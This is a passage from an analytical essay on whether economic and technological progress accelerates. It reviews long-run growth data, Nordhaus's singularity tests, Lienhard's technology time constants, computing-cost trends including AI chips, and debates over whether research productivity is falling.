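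Garfinkel also thinks a single transition, the Industrial Revolution, explains the curve better than thousands of years of gradual acceleration, since almost all of the clear rise in growth comes after 1500. The table gives this view some support. Between 1000 BC and AD 1500, the growth rate fell from 0.12% to 0.04% and then rose to 0.09%, with no upward trend, even though population grew more than eightfold. Roodman has accepted that the data are so poor that elaborate mathematics may add little to a verbal argument. He also pointed out that critics have to state how large the errors around a rival curve may be, because otherwise any curve fits.

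Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, weighed both accounts in *A note on historical economic growth* and found the past data ambiguous. He considers it undisputed that the industrial phase has been far shorter than the earlier ones and that growth has been dramatically faster during it. A simple calculation supports the claim about faster growth without ancient data. A population growing at 1% a year would go from two people to eight billion in about 2,200 years. Humanity is far older than that, so for most of its existence its population must have grown much more slowly than it did in the twentieth century.

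The choice between fitting one curve and fitting several matters more for forecasts than for describing the past. If the growth rate has always risen with the size of the economy, acceleration should resume unless the mechanism behind it has stopped working. If the growth rate rose in one or two jumps, forecasters cannot tell from past rates alone whether another jump is coming, and have to argue from the particular technology that might cause it.

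### How falling birth rates broke the loop

The mechanism broke down in the second half of the twentieth century. The blog essay *1960* (2019) plots the doubling time of the world economy against the date. For most of history the points fall close to a straight line that would reach zero early in the twenty-first century, but around 1960 they depart from it.

Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had published a similar line for population that year. They fitted a formula to two thousand years of estimates, and it gave an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. They chose the exact day partly as a joke, but the formula stayed close to the true figures for about three decades. It then overshot, giving about 27 billion people for 2020, when the world had 7.8 billion.

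The cause was a fall in births. In Kremer's loop, higher income leads to more surviving children and so to more inventors. But in one country after another, people had smaller families as they became richer and better educated. Women worldwide had an average of about five children in the 1960s and now have little more than two. Population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in that decade and has since dropped below 1%. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, in which births rise with income in poor societies and fall with it in rich ones.

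After this change, better technology raised income per person but no longer increased the population. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that this explains both the acceleration of world output over ten thousand years and the steady growth of income per person in the richest countries for the last 150. The growth rate rose while labour, capital and technology could all increase with output, then levelled off once labour stopped doing so. Davidson's case for a new acceleration, like Patel's, is that AI able to replace workers would let the supply of labour grow with output again.

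Growth in world output has slowed since the 1960s. According to a passage quoted on the web page *Hyperbolic growth*, the world economy grew by about 6% a year in 1965 and by about 3.5% after output had doubled three times, and the fastest growth may already be in the past. Those rates imply doubling times of about 12 and 20 years. Starting in 1965 exaggerates the slowdown, because growth was unusually strong that decade, while Europe and Japan were catching up with the United States. Still, three doublings without acceleration are strong evidence that the old pattern has not continued.

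### Two per cent a year, with variations

To study how new technology affects growth without the effect of catching up, economists usually look at the United States, which has been at or near the technological frontier since the late nineteenth century. Its output per person has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years, enough to multiply income nearly twentyfold. Charles Jones, who published the feedback equation, tested how steady that growth had been by fitting a trend to the years 1880 to 1929 and extending it to 1987, past the Depression, a world war and the arrival of computers. The extended trend was only about 5% off the actual level of output per person in 1987. The number of researchers rose throughout, so the steady growth did not come from a constant research effort.

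Productivity grew less steadily than income. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon calculated that output per hour grew by 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8% from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6% from 1970 to 2014. Growth in output per person varied less because hours worked per person fell in the middle period, as Americans shortened their working week, and rose after 1970, as many more women took paid jobs.

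The contrast is sharper for total factor productivity, which by Gordon's figures grew by about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970. Growth then fell to 0.6%, recovered to 1.0% in the decade from 1994, when businesses were adopting computers and the internet, and dropped to 0.4% in the decade after that. Gordon attributes the fast growth before 1970 to inventions, including electricity and the internal combustion engine, whose main benefits could be gained only once. He expected slow growth to continue.

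Gordon's history is evidence against the idea that each generation of tools automatically raises the growth rate. Engineers after 1970 had better tools than engineers in the 1930s, including computers, but productivity grew more slowly. The slowdown doesn't show that the tools failed to help, and the contrast between Gordon's periods depends partly on where he drew the boundaries.

Productivity growth has picked up since he wrote. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, according to official figures published on 5 November and reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It grew by 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. Productivity would double in about 47 years at the earlier rate and about 32 years at the newer one.

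The 3.6% in the headline is a single quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate. Such figures vary widely, and the rate for the third quarter of 2025 was 5.2%. Productivity in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Mutikani, in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, adds that economists and policymakers still only hope that spending on AI will bring large productivity gains.

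Revisions are another reason for caution. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of average productivity growth in the current cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%, largely because people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated. In September the average stood at 2.1%, which the Bureau noted was the same as the rate since 1947. The recent improvement has therefore brought American productivity growth back to its post-war average, which is still below the pace of Gordon's best half-century. An acceleration would also be slow to show in these data, because at about 2% a year productivity takes more than a century to double three times.

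### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) looks for early warning signs of a singularity, a point after which progress in computing spreads through the whole economy and growth accelerates sharply. The outcome in his model depends on how easily computers and software, which he calls information capital, can replace other inputs, above all labour.

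The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace labour with information capital. Suppose it is 1.25 and the price of information capital falls by 10% relative to wages. Firms then use about 14% more of it per worker, so spending on it rises relative to spending on labour. As the price keeps falling, this fast-improving input makes up a growing share of the economy. If the elasticity is below 1, spending on information capital falls relative to spending on labour as its price drops, and the slowly improving parts of the economy hold back growth.

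Hanson's review of the paper, *Failed Singularity Model*, describes a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that becomes 10% more productive every year. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, whereas in Kremer's account it accelerates because new ideas arrive faster.

If an economy were on this path, several statistics would move in predictable directions long before growth became extreme. Nordhaus checked six of them, mainly in American data.

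| What he measured | What should happen as a singularity approaches | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Rises | Had slowed |
| Share of income going to capital | Rises towards 100% | Rising, but about a century from that level |
| Price of capital goods | Falls faster and faster | Falling slowly outside computing |
| Capital stock relative to output | Rises | Had fallen slightly |
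| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Rising, but more than a century from that level |
| Wage growth | Rises | Had slowed |

Two of Nordhaus's six tests for an approaching singularity pass and four fail. The two that pass are the share of income going to capital and the share of information in the capital stock, which are both moving in the direction expected if a singularity were approaching. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, and that it would come after 2100 if those two trends continued.

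Productivity growth has recovered in the newest American figures. The Tribune reports that labour's share of business output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Capital received the other 47%, though its share can also rise because firms face less competition and charge higher prices. Hourly pay after inflation rose by only 1.0% over the year, less than half as fast as productivity.

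Nordhaus's results are good evidence that ordinary computing, as it spread from the 1960s to the 2010s, was not leading to explosive economic growth. They are much weaker evidence about AI systems that could take over whole jobs, because such systems would raise the elasticity itself. If that change came within a few years, there would be little warning in the statistics, because firms would have to install the systems before capital's share or productivity moved.

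Over the whole of history, growth has accelerated in the strict sense, with the time output takes to double falling from thousands of years to decades. Nobody can reconstruct the path well enough to say whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps. Over the last century and a half, growth per person in the leading economy has held near 2%, and since the 1960s world output has grown more slowly than before. Kremer's loop explains the difference between the long acceleration and this recent record if what mattered was the number of people having ideas, which rose with output until birth rates fell. In that case, the long acceleration is not evidence that better tools alone can keep raising the growth rate, but it does show that growth can accelerate when output adds to the supply of inventors.

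## How fast individual technologies improve

National productivity figures average over thousands of technologies, so they could miss an acceleration in some of them. Engineers have better data on single devices, because they can measure how well a clock keeps time or how much work an engine gets from its coal. In *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, Lienhard (1979) used such records for fourteen technologies, from the mechanical clock to the integrated circuit, to test whether the pace of improvement had changed.

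### Fourteen technologies since 1400

Lienhard included a technology only if it took many inventions to perfect and he could express its quality as a number. Engineers also had to be trying to raise that number, limited only by their ingenuity and the supporting technology. He left out bridge spans and building heights because he doubted that people wanted size for its own sake, but he kept the depth of wells because drillers wanted the oil. He ended a series when the technology reached a natural limit or a different kind of device replaced it.

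He then fitted a constant growth rate to each series. If quality rises *n*-fold in thirty years, roughly an engineer's working life, its time constant is 30/ln *n* years, the time quality takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Doubling takes about 70% as long. Early mechanical clocks were wrong by perhaps half an hour a day, while a clock at the US Naval Observatory in 1904 was wrong by 0.015 seconds a day. That improvement took five centuries, so it amounts to only about one doubling per working life.

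| Technology and measure | Years covered | Gain in 30 years at that rate | Time constant (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95-fold | 45.1 |
| Steam power, efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5-fold | 32.6 |
| Human flight, height | 1792–1961 | 2.64-fold | 31.0 |
| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86-fold | 48.5 |
| Drilled wells, depth | 1841–1962 | 2.52-fold | 32.5 |
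| Refrigeration, coldness | 1860–1936 | 21.5-fold | 9.8 |
| Diving vehicles, depth | 1865–1960 | 3.46-fold | 24.2 |
| Electric bulbs, light per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4-fold | 16.1 |
| Air transport, speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1-fold | 13 |
| Radio, broadcast frequency | 1896–1960 | 18,500-fold | 3.1 |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets, height | 1926–1957 | 807-fold | 4.5 |
| Particle accelerators, energy | 1930–1960 | 100,000-fold | 2.6 |
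| Computers, speed of addition | 1945–1970 | trillion-fold | 1.1 |
| Integrated circuits, components | 1959–1976 | 2-billion-fold | 1.4 |

The four technologies begun before 1832 have time constants averaging about forty years. For those begun later, Lienhard fitted a curve in which the time constant halves about every 25 years, so each new technology improves faster than its predecessors.

He also found that a technology keeps improving at its own rate once it is established. Land vehicles gained speed no faster after the 1830s than before, and kept the same rate even after aircraft overtook them. If he was right, the growth rate rises only when people switch from a slowly improving technology to a newer one that improves faster.

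Lienhard concluded that technology had suddenly begun "to breed more technology". He linked the change to the arrival of industrial research laboratories and large numbers of trained engineers, so the cause may be a larger research effort rather than better tools.

### Problems with the sample and the forecast

Four technologies are weak evidence that progress ran at a constant pace until 1832, and one of them, human flight, hardly belongs in the group because its rate comes mostly from the twentieth century. A balloon reached 9,000 feet in 1783, but for well over a century nobody could go much higher because fliers had no breathing equipment.

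Each technology's rate of improvement appears constant partly because of Lienhard's rules for where a series ends. He ended the clock series in the 1920s because far more accurate electrical and atomic clocks then replaced mechanical ones. Someone who treated timekeeping as one technology would have found a sharp acceleration. Similarly, steam engines stopped following their earlier trend after about 1850, and he classed them as complete. Because he treated slowdowns as completion and jumps as replacement, and excluded both, the remaining data are likely to follow a fairly straight line.

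The choice of measure can change a result just as much. Lienhard measured coldness by the inverse of absolute temperature, which rises without limit as the temperature approaches absolute zero. By this measure, coldness rose about 250-fold between 1860 and 1908. Measured in degrees below room temperature, the same experiments went from 65 to 294, a 4.5-fold increase, with only four degrees left before absolute zero. Physicists have good reasons to use the inverse scale, but it partly explains why refrigeration appears to have improved so fast. The measure for radio is even more doubtful, since it is hard to say in what sense a higher broadcast frequency makes a radio thousands of times better.

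The newest technologies on the list are also mostly electrical. Wells, begun in 1841, improved no faster than steam engines had a century earlier, while radio, accelerators, computers and circuits all have time constants below four years. With only fourteen cases, Lienhard could not separate the effect of being new from that of being electrical.

He forecast that if the trend continued, a device invented in 1979 would improve by a factor of 2.7 every eight months, or five-million-fold in a decade. This forecast can be checked against later data. By his equation, the same 2.7-fold improvement would take about four months for a device invented in 2000 and about nine weeks for one invented in 2026.

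Few technologies have improved nearly as fast as Lienhard's equation predicts. Shiltsev (2011), in *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems*, calculated this time constant for a range of machines and scientific searches. For the light from a light-emitting diode, it was 3.3 years between 1969 and 2000. These diodes were invented in the early 1960s, and Lienhard's equation gives about one year for a device from that time. The yearly count of newly found planets around other stars had a time constant of 4.2 years from 1991. The shortest on the list was 1.6 years, for the world's fastest computers.

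Shiltsev's figures also suggest that an established technology doesn't keep improving at the same rate. For the number of components on an integrated circuit, Lienhard found a time constant of 1.4 years up to 1976, while Shiltsev found 2.7 years for 1971 to 2009, about half the pace. Lienhard had measured most of his fastest technologies over only two or three decades near their start, when improvement is often quickest.

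The computation that developers use to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. That is a time constant of seven and a half months, roughly what Lienhard forecast for 1979. But training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, so most of the increase comes from larger budgets. The rest comes from a gain of about 43% a year in computation per dollar, which is much slower and closer to what Lienhard meant by improvement.

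### Computing power per dollar

The best-known trend in technology is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, first described it in 1965. It is not a law of nature, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) points out, and Moore himself revised the doubling time from one year to two in 1975. Tuomi complains in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that people have since applied the name to speed, prices and much else, often far beyond Moore's assumptions. Arnold Kling, discussing Tuomi's work, writes that the data for several popular versions of the law suggest a doubling time closer to three years than to the usual eighteen months.

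Moore's law describes steady growth, but Kurzweil (2001) claims in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that growth in computing power is accelerating. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, using 49 well-known calculators and computers, the oldest of which were mechanical devices used in the 1890 US census. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. In the model he built to explain this, better computers alone produce steady growth, and rising spending on computing makes that growth accelerate.

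Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, found from data on 150 machines that computing was accelerating. Computing power per dollar rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940, doubling about every four years, and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, doubling about every two. Moravec estimated that by the 1990s it was doubling every year, or growing a thousandfold every ten years.

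The pre-war part of this history is open to dispute. In *The Progress of Computing* (2002), Nordhaus estimated that performance had improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, far less than Moravec's thousandfold in forty years. The published version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), reports a major break in the trend around the war. On Nordhaus's figures, the switch to electronics was one large jump, and the smooth acceleration before 1940 mostly disappears. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), an investor's post on steve.blog, instead claims that wars and depressions made no meaningful difference to the long-term trend.

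The years after 2001 are a better test, because Kurzweil could not have chosen his machines or his formula to fit them. His formula gives a doubling time of about 14 months in 2001 and 11 months in 2023. Growth was close to this at first. Data collected by the research project AI Impacts show computing per dollar rising 77% a year from 2000 to 2014, or doubling every 15 months. But Rik Blok, who had tracked the prices of computer components since the 1990s (*Trends in Computing*, 2011), saw "a dramatic slowdown" when he updated his data to 2021.

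The newest figures are for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the performance an average dollar bought rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (with a statistical uncertainty of 1.4 to 2.3 years). Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016. That also works out to a doubling every 1.7 years over the nine-year period.

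The doubling time shrank for most of the twentieth century, reached a little over a year around 2000 and has since lengthened. The later series measure something slightly different from Kurzweil's. Epoch AI counts the price of the chip rather than the whole computer, and uses the peak speed on the maker's specification sheet. Nvidia also earns high margins while AI chips are in demand, so the price of its chips has probably fallen more slowly than the technology would allow. Epoch AI estimates what Google itself pays for its TPU v6e, and at that price the chip delivers about two and a half times as much computation per dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025.

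The AI-chip series also shows how short records can mislead. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The later data alone would suggest a return to Kurzweil's yearly doubling.

Kurzweil also forecast that $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 1.4 million billion bit-operations a second by Epoch AI's count. Divided by eight to count arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, that is about 0.18 million billion calculations a second, roughly a hundredth of his figure. Closing the gap would take between six and seven doublings, or about eleven years at the present rate. Inflation since 2001 accounts for a small part of the gap. His forecast, made more than two decades ahead, was much better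 than a straight-line guess would have been, but the error lies in the part of his theory that concerns acceleration.

### Steady and accelerating curves elsewhere

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested for acceleration more carefully than Kurzweil had. They used six data series, which tracked the performance and cost of storing, transmitting and processing information. Five began in the nineteenth century. Steady exponential growth fitted none of the six adequately, and the doubling time of each had shrunk by a statistically significant amount.

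Nagy and colleagues then compared three curves that can describe such a record: a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date; Kurzweil's double exponential, whose growth rate rises forever without becoming infinite; and two steady exponentials joined at a break. All three fitted about equally well. The two-part curve scored best on five of the six measures, but Nagy and colleagues considered the differences too small to show which curve was right. The three curves nevertheless lead to very different futures, a problem that also arises with the long record of world output. The data used by Nagy and colleagues also end before the slowdown in computing that Blok described.

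Studies that cover shorter periods and a wider range of technologies usually find steady growth. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, start from the observation that performance typically improves at a constant rate within a field, but that this rate ranges from 3% to 65% a year across fields. At those rates, performance doubles in about 23 years in the slowest field and about 1.4 years in the fastest. They attribute the steady growth to inventors combining existing ideas into new ones, which can be combined again.

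One explanation attributes the differences between fields to two features of design. The first is how closely the parts depend on each other. In machines that carry power, a transmitter must match its receiver, components do several jobs at once to save space, and waste heat from one part causes trouble for the rest, so an engineer who improves one component often has to redesign others. Designers of chips that handle information can keep the parts more separate. The second is how much a technology gains from a change of size. A blast furnace twice as large produces iron at about 40% lower cost, whereas other devices gain most from becoming smaller.

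This is a serious alternative to Lienhard's account because it ties the rate of improvement to the kind of device rather than to when people invented it. Newer technologies would then improve faster only because more of them process information. This explanation also limits how much progress can accelerate when one technology replaces another. If a task moves from a field improving at 3% a year to one improving at 65%, its rate of improvement jumps, but it can jump again only if somebody finds an even faster field.

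Faster growth in production could also speed improvement. MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* reports that Moore's law, generalized to mean steady improvement over time, fits past data about as well as Wright's law, under which each doubling of total production cuts costs by a fixed percentage. The two are hard to distinguish while production grows steadily. If factories suddenly expanded, Wright's law would predict faster progress, even without better tools for engineers.

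The longest acceleration claimed for any technology is in weapons. In *Discovering a Regularity*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) collected data on more than 120 infantry weapons since about 1200, from longbows to assault rifles. No single property rose regularly, so they combined projectile speed, range, projectile mass and rate of fire into one index, which fitted a smoothly accelerating curve. Their equation implies that the index's doubling time was about 180 years around 1300, 30 years around 1800 and 23 years around 2000.

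The researchers compared five curves, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Steady growth scored worst, but it still explained 94% of the variation, against 96% for the best. Two steady exponentials with a break in 1832, a date the researchers took from Lienhard, scored highest. But they preferred a smooth curve because it was simpler and made smaller errors when fitted to early weapons and used to predict later ones. That test put the curve with the break at a disadvantage, since nobody working from data up to 1800 could have known what would happen after 1832.

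Kott and colleagues fitted the index's weights for features such as range and rate of fire together with each curve, instead of setting them in advance, so that the index would follow the curve as closely as possible. When they assumed steady growth, rate of fire received almost no weight, and they rejected that result as implausible. Much of the curve's regularity therefore comes from the method, although soldiers' weapons have clearly improved faster in the last two centuries than in the Middle Ages.

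### How S-curves add up

Most technologies eventually follow an S-curve, in which improvement is slow while people learn to make the technology work, then rapid, then slow again as it approaches a limit. Shiltsev describes the last two stages at the Tevatron, an American particle collider. About 30 improvements, averaging 14% each, raised its collision rate fiftyfold. The time constant of this growth was 0.7 years during the start-up, 2.0 years from 2002 to 2007 and 8.6 years after that, as the physicists ran out of ideas.

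In the simplest mathematical S-curve, the logistic, performance *y* grows at a rate of k(1 − y/L), where *L* is the limit and *k* the starting growth rate. The growth rate is highest at the beginning and falls throughout, even where the curve looks steepest on an ordinary plot. A technology that follows this curve never accelerates in the sense used here. If the performance of a whole field accelerates, the reason must be how one technology follows another.

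Kurzweil described computing as a chain of five such technologies, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Each took over as the one before approached its limits. Suppose each technology in a chain improves performance a hundredfold before it levels off. If each takes 20 years, performance doubles about every three years on average, and growth across the chain is steady. If they take 20, 10 and 5 years, the average doubling time falls from three years to nine months. If a successor is late, performance plateaus until it arrives. S-curves are therefore compatible with steady growth, acceleration and stagnation, and only data on the successors can show which is happening.

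A new technology may also be worse than the one it replaces for a long time. By Kott and colleagues' formula, a handgun of 1350 scored only about a sixth as high as a longbow of 1180. It shot faster projectiles, but it had a third of the range and a tenth of the rate of fire. Charts that show only the best performance so far, like those of Nagy and colleagues, correctly show what the best available machine could do, but they leave out the years of slow work on a new technology before it passes the old one.

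Choosing which technologies to include after their progress is known introduces a more serious bias. Computing attracts attention because new technologies kept succeeding old ones. Air speed had a similar record for a while, rising tenfold every thirty years until 1967 in Lienhard's series. At that rate, the 2,070 miles an hour that a Lockheed jet reached in 1965 would have become about 21,000 by 1995. Lienhard doubted that anyone still wanted such speeds, and according to Kay, passengers crossing the Atlantic in 1999 travelled no faster than those in 1969. A collection that includes computers but stops following aircraft in 1967 will suggest more acceleration than there was. Nagy and colleagues quote a related warning from the investor Steve Jurvetson that people who pick segments of a trend after the event can use them to support any story.

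Kurzweil came close to avoiding this bias in 2001. He expected flat silicon chips to reach their limits by 2019 and listed possible successors, including three-dimensional chips, carbon nanotubes, and optical, DNA and quantum computing. Manufacturers have since stacked some components in layers, but the AI chips in Epoch AI's data are still silicon integrated circuits, the fifth technology in his chain.

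## How much research each advance takes

Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a processor about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but they had to keep adding researchers to do it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

### Steady growth with more and more researchers

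The feedback equation, as used so far, holds research input fixed. If *R* is the number of researchers and progress is proportional to it, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = c·R·A^φ

Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, g = c·R/A^(1−φ). If φ is below 1, the bottom of this fraction rises as technology advances, so growth slows unless *R* rises too. Growth holds steady only if *R* grows at the same percentage rate as A^(1−φ), which is (1−φ)·g. If the number of researchers grows at a rate *n*, then n = (1−φ)·g, and the long-run growth rate is:

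g = n/(1−φ)

Growth tends towards this rate. If technology advances faster, the remaining problems become harder more quickly than the number of researchers rises, and growth slows. Growth picks up if technology advances more slowly, because the number of researchers then rises faster than the difficulty. When the number of researchers stops rising, *n* is zero and the growth rate falls towards zero, although technology still improves. At φ = 1 the formula no longer applies, because the growth rate is then proportional to *R*, and a growing number of researchers would make growth accelerate.

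For example, *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) reports that the stock of ideas grew by 1.61% a year while the number of researchers grew by 4.2%. So 1 − φ is 4.2 divided by 1.61, or 2.6, and φ is −1.6. A negative φ means that past discoveries make further gains harder, even gains of the same absolute size. With the same number of researchers, doubling the stock of ideas would cut its yearly gain to a third and its growth rate to a sixth. If the number of researchers grew by only 1% a year, growth in the stock of ideas would eventually settle at about 0.38% a year, and the stock would take about 180 years to double instead of 43.

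A country can expand its research force faster than its population by moving people out of other jobs, but not forever. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2021) estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of American growth since 1950. The rest came from better education, a better allocation of resources and a rising share of the world's people in research, and none of these gains can continue indefinitely. Education makes each researcher more productive, for example, but a generation that spends as long in school as its parents did gains nothing further from it. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) argues that in the long run living standards can grow only as fast as the worldwide number of people looking for ideas allows. This is a weaker form of Kremer's loop, and falling birth rates threaten it in the same way.

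### Research productivity in chips, crops and medicine

Bloom and colleagues tested whether research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, stays constant. In the equation, research productivity equals c·A^(φ−1), so it is constant only if φ is 1. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of men with university degrees. This converts spending on laboratories and equipment into an equivalent number of researchers, and gives less weight to less talented researchers if they earn less.

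The table's results come from the working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). The implied φ is 1 minus their estimate of how steeply research productivity falls as the technology advances.

| What improved | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold | −2.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold | 0.8 |
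| Corn yields, seed research | 1969–2009 | Up 23-fold | Down 52-fold | −6.2 |
| Wheat yields, seed research | 1969–2009 | Up 6-fold | Down 12-fold | −5.8 |
| Cotton yields, seed and crop protection | 1969–2009 | Up 1.7-fold | Up 1.7-fold | 1.9 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | Up 9-fold | Down 5-fold | not comparable |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | Up 24-fold | Down 25-fold | not comparable |
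| Sales of listed companies | three decades from 1980 | Up 4-fold | Down 9-fold | −0.1 |

For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. Cotton is the only item in the table whose research productivity didn't fall, and that holds only if crop protection counts as research. Counting seed research alone, it fell almost fourfold.

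Among the main examples, chips have the strongest feedback, even though their research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, one of the steepest declines. The number of transistors on a chip was growing by 35% a year, so each doubling raised the research effort needed to maintain that pace by only about 15%. In the whole economy, each doubling of productivity raised the effort needed to maintain growth more than tenfold. Chip companies needed so many more researchers because they went through so many doublings, and demand for better chips made the expense worthwhile.

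Research can get easier before it gets harder, as it did in medicine. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, up considerably from 1975, but with just over one by 2006. Trends can therefore run in opposite directions within one field, which a single estimate of φ can obscure.

To see whether such cases were typical, Bloom and colleagues also examined publicly traded companies. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of them, on average by about 10% a year. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, cites a later study that found the same pattern among firms in Germany and China. Sales are a rough measure of invention, though, because a company's sales can grow more slowly just because it faces stronger competitors.

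### What counts as an idea, and what counts as research

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, objects that the measured change in research productivity depends on how much one idea is supposed to achieve. Researchers became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014 if each idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but about 64,000 times more productive if each adds a fixed number. Both calculations are correct. The first shows that φ is below 1 and the second that it is above zero, so a φ of 0.8 is consistent with both.

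Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Acceleration in the sense used here requires that benchmark, because the dividing line is φ = 1. But Guzey and colleagues are right that the medical results don't belong in the same comparison, because they measure years of life added rather than percentage growth.

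They also question which research counts. Much of Intel's later research had little to do with packing more transistors onto a chip, since semiconductors fell from 75% of its patents in 1970 to 8% by 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, the estimated rise in research effort fell from 18-fold to eightfold. Guzey and colleagues eliminate the remaining eightfold rise by assuming that half of the semiconductor research went into other devices, such as solar cells, and that the average researcher had become a quarter as productive because the best people had moved into software. They offer this as a hypothetical exercise and think it implausible that the effort per doubling stayed constant. Using the eightfold figure would raise φ only from 0.80 to 0.86.

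Duplicated effort matters more for the estimate. If researchers repeat one another's work, doubling their number produces less than twice the progress. Economists allow for this by replacing *R* with R^λ, where λ is below 1, which makes long-run growth λn/(1−φ). In the worked example, a λ of 0.5 would raise φ from −1.6 to −0.3. Bloom and colleagues reply that a gradual expansion should cause less duplication than a sudden one, and that even halving the growth in research effort would not reverse their main result. The exact values of φ are therefore doubtful, but steady growth with a growing research force implies a φ below 1 as long as the extra researchers contribute anything.

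Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity has fallen even more across the whole economy than in chips. Research may get harder within each product line while inventors keep opening new ones, as electric power followed steam and gene editing followed the semiconductor. Case studies of corn or chips would miss this, but the economy-wide figures include every new product line. Research productivity in new product lines could still have been constant if all the additional researchers went into improving existing products and the number inventing new kinds of product never rose. Bloom and colleagues think this unlikely in a growing population.

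That reply relies on total factor productivity, which Guzey and colleagues consider a very poor measure of innovation. It fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, even though the number of transistors on an Intel processor rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy increased by 2.6 years. But the measurement error would have to be enormous to explain the apparent fall in research productivity over eight decades. If research productivity had been constant, a 23-fold rise in effort would have raised growth from 1 or 2% a year to more than 20%, and statisticians could hardly have missed that.

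### Counting patents instead of growth

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), the largest reassessment, separates finding ideas from turning them into growth. It linked patents to confidential census records for American firms from 1977 to 2021. Research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, as Bloom and colleagues would expect, but patents per dollar of research rose. The ratio fell only among listed companies, which many earlier studies used.

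Within a firm, 10% more research spending went with about 2.5% more patents at the start of the period and nearly 5% more at the end. Firms whose patent holdings grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster. This link did not weaken, which suggests that firms were not simply patenting more trivial inventions. Fort and colleagues found that the growth in sales per worker that remained after allowing for patents did decline.

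Patents per research dollar have risen about 50% for the average firm since 1977, according to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, though firms varied so much that the true change might be zero. The essay attributes the slowdown in growth to markets, citing research that individual firms' productivity has grown as fast as before, but less productive firms have gained market share at the expense of more productive ones. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) suggests another reason, based on data on American manufacturers between 1976 and 2018. Research has become more effective at raising a firm's productivity, but it also makes rivals' technology obsolete sooner, so each gain lasts for less time.

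These findings conflict less with those of Bloom and colleagues than the titles suggest. Patents per dollar measure the number of new ideas, not the percentage by which they raise the existing stock. If φ were 1, a fourfold increase in the stock of ideas would let the same research effort find four times as many new ones. If it found only 50% more, φ would be about 0.3. So if patents are a fair count of ideas, the census data are evidence that earlier ideas help people find later ones, but not that they help enough to keep the growth rate from falling without an increase in research. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that the unpatented ones might matter more for growth.

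### The burden of knowledge

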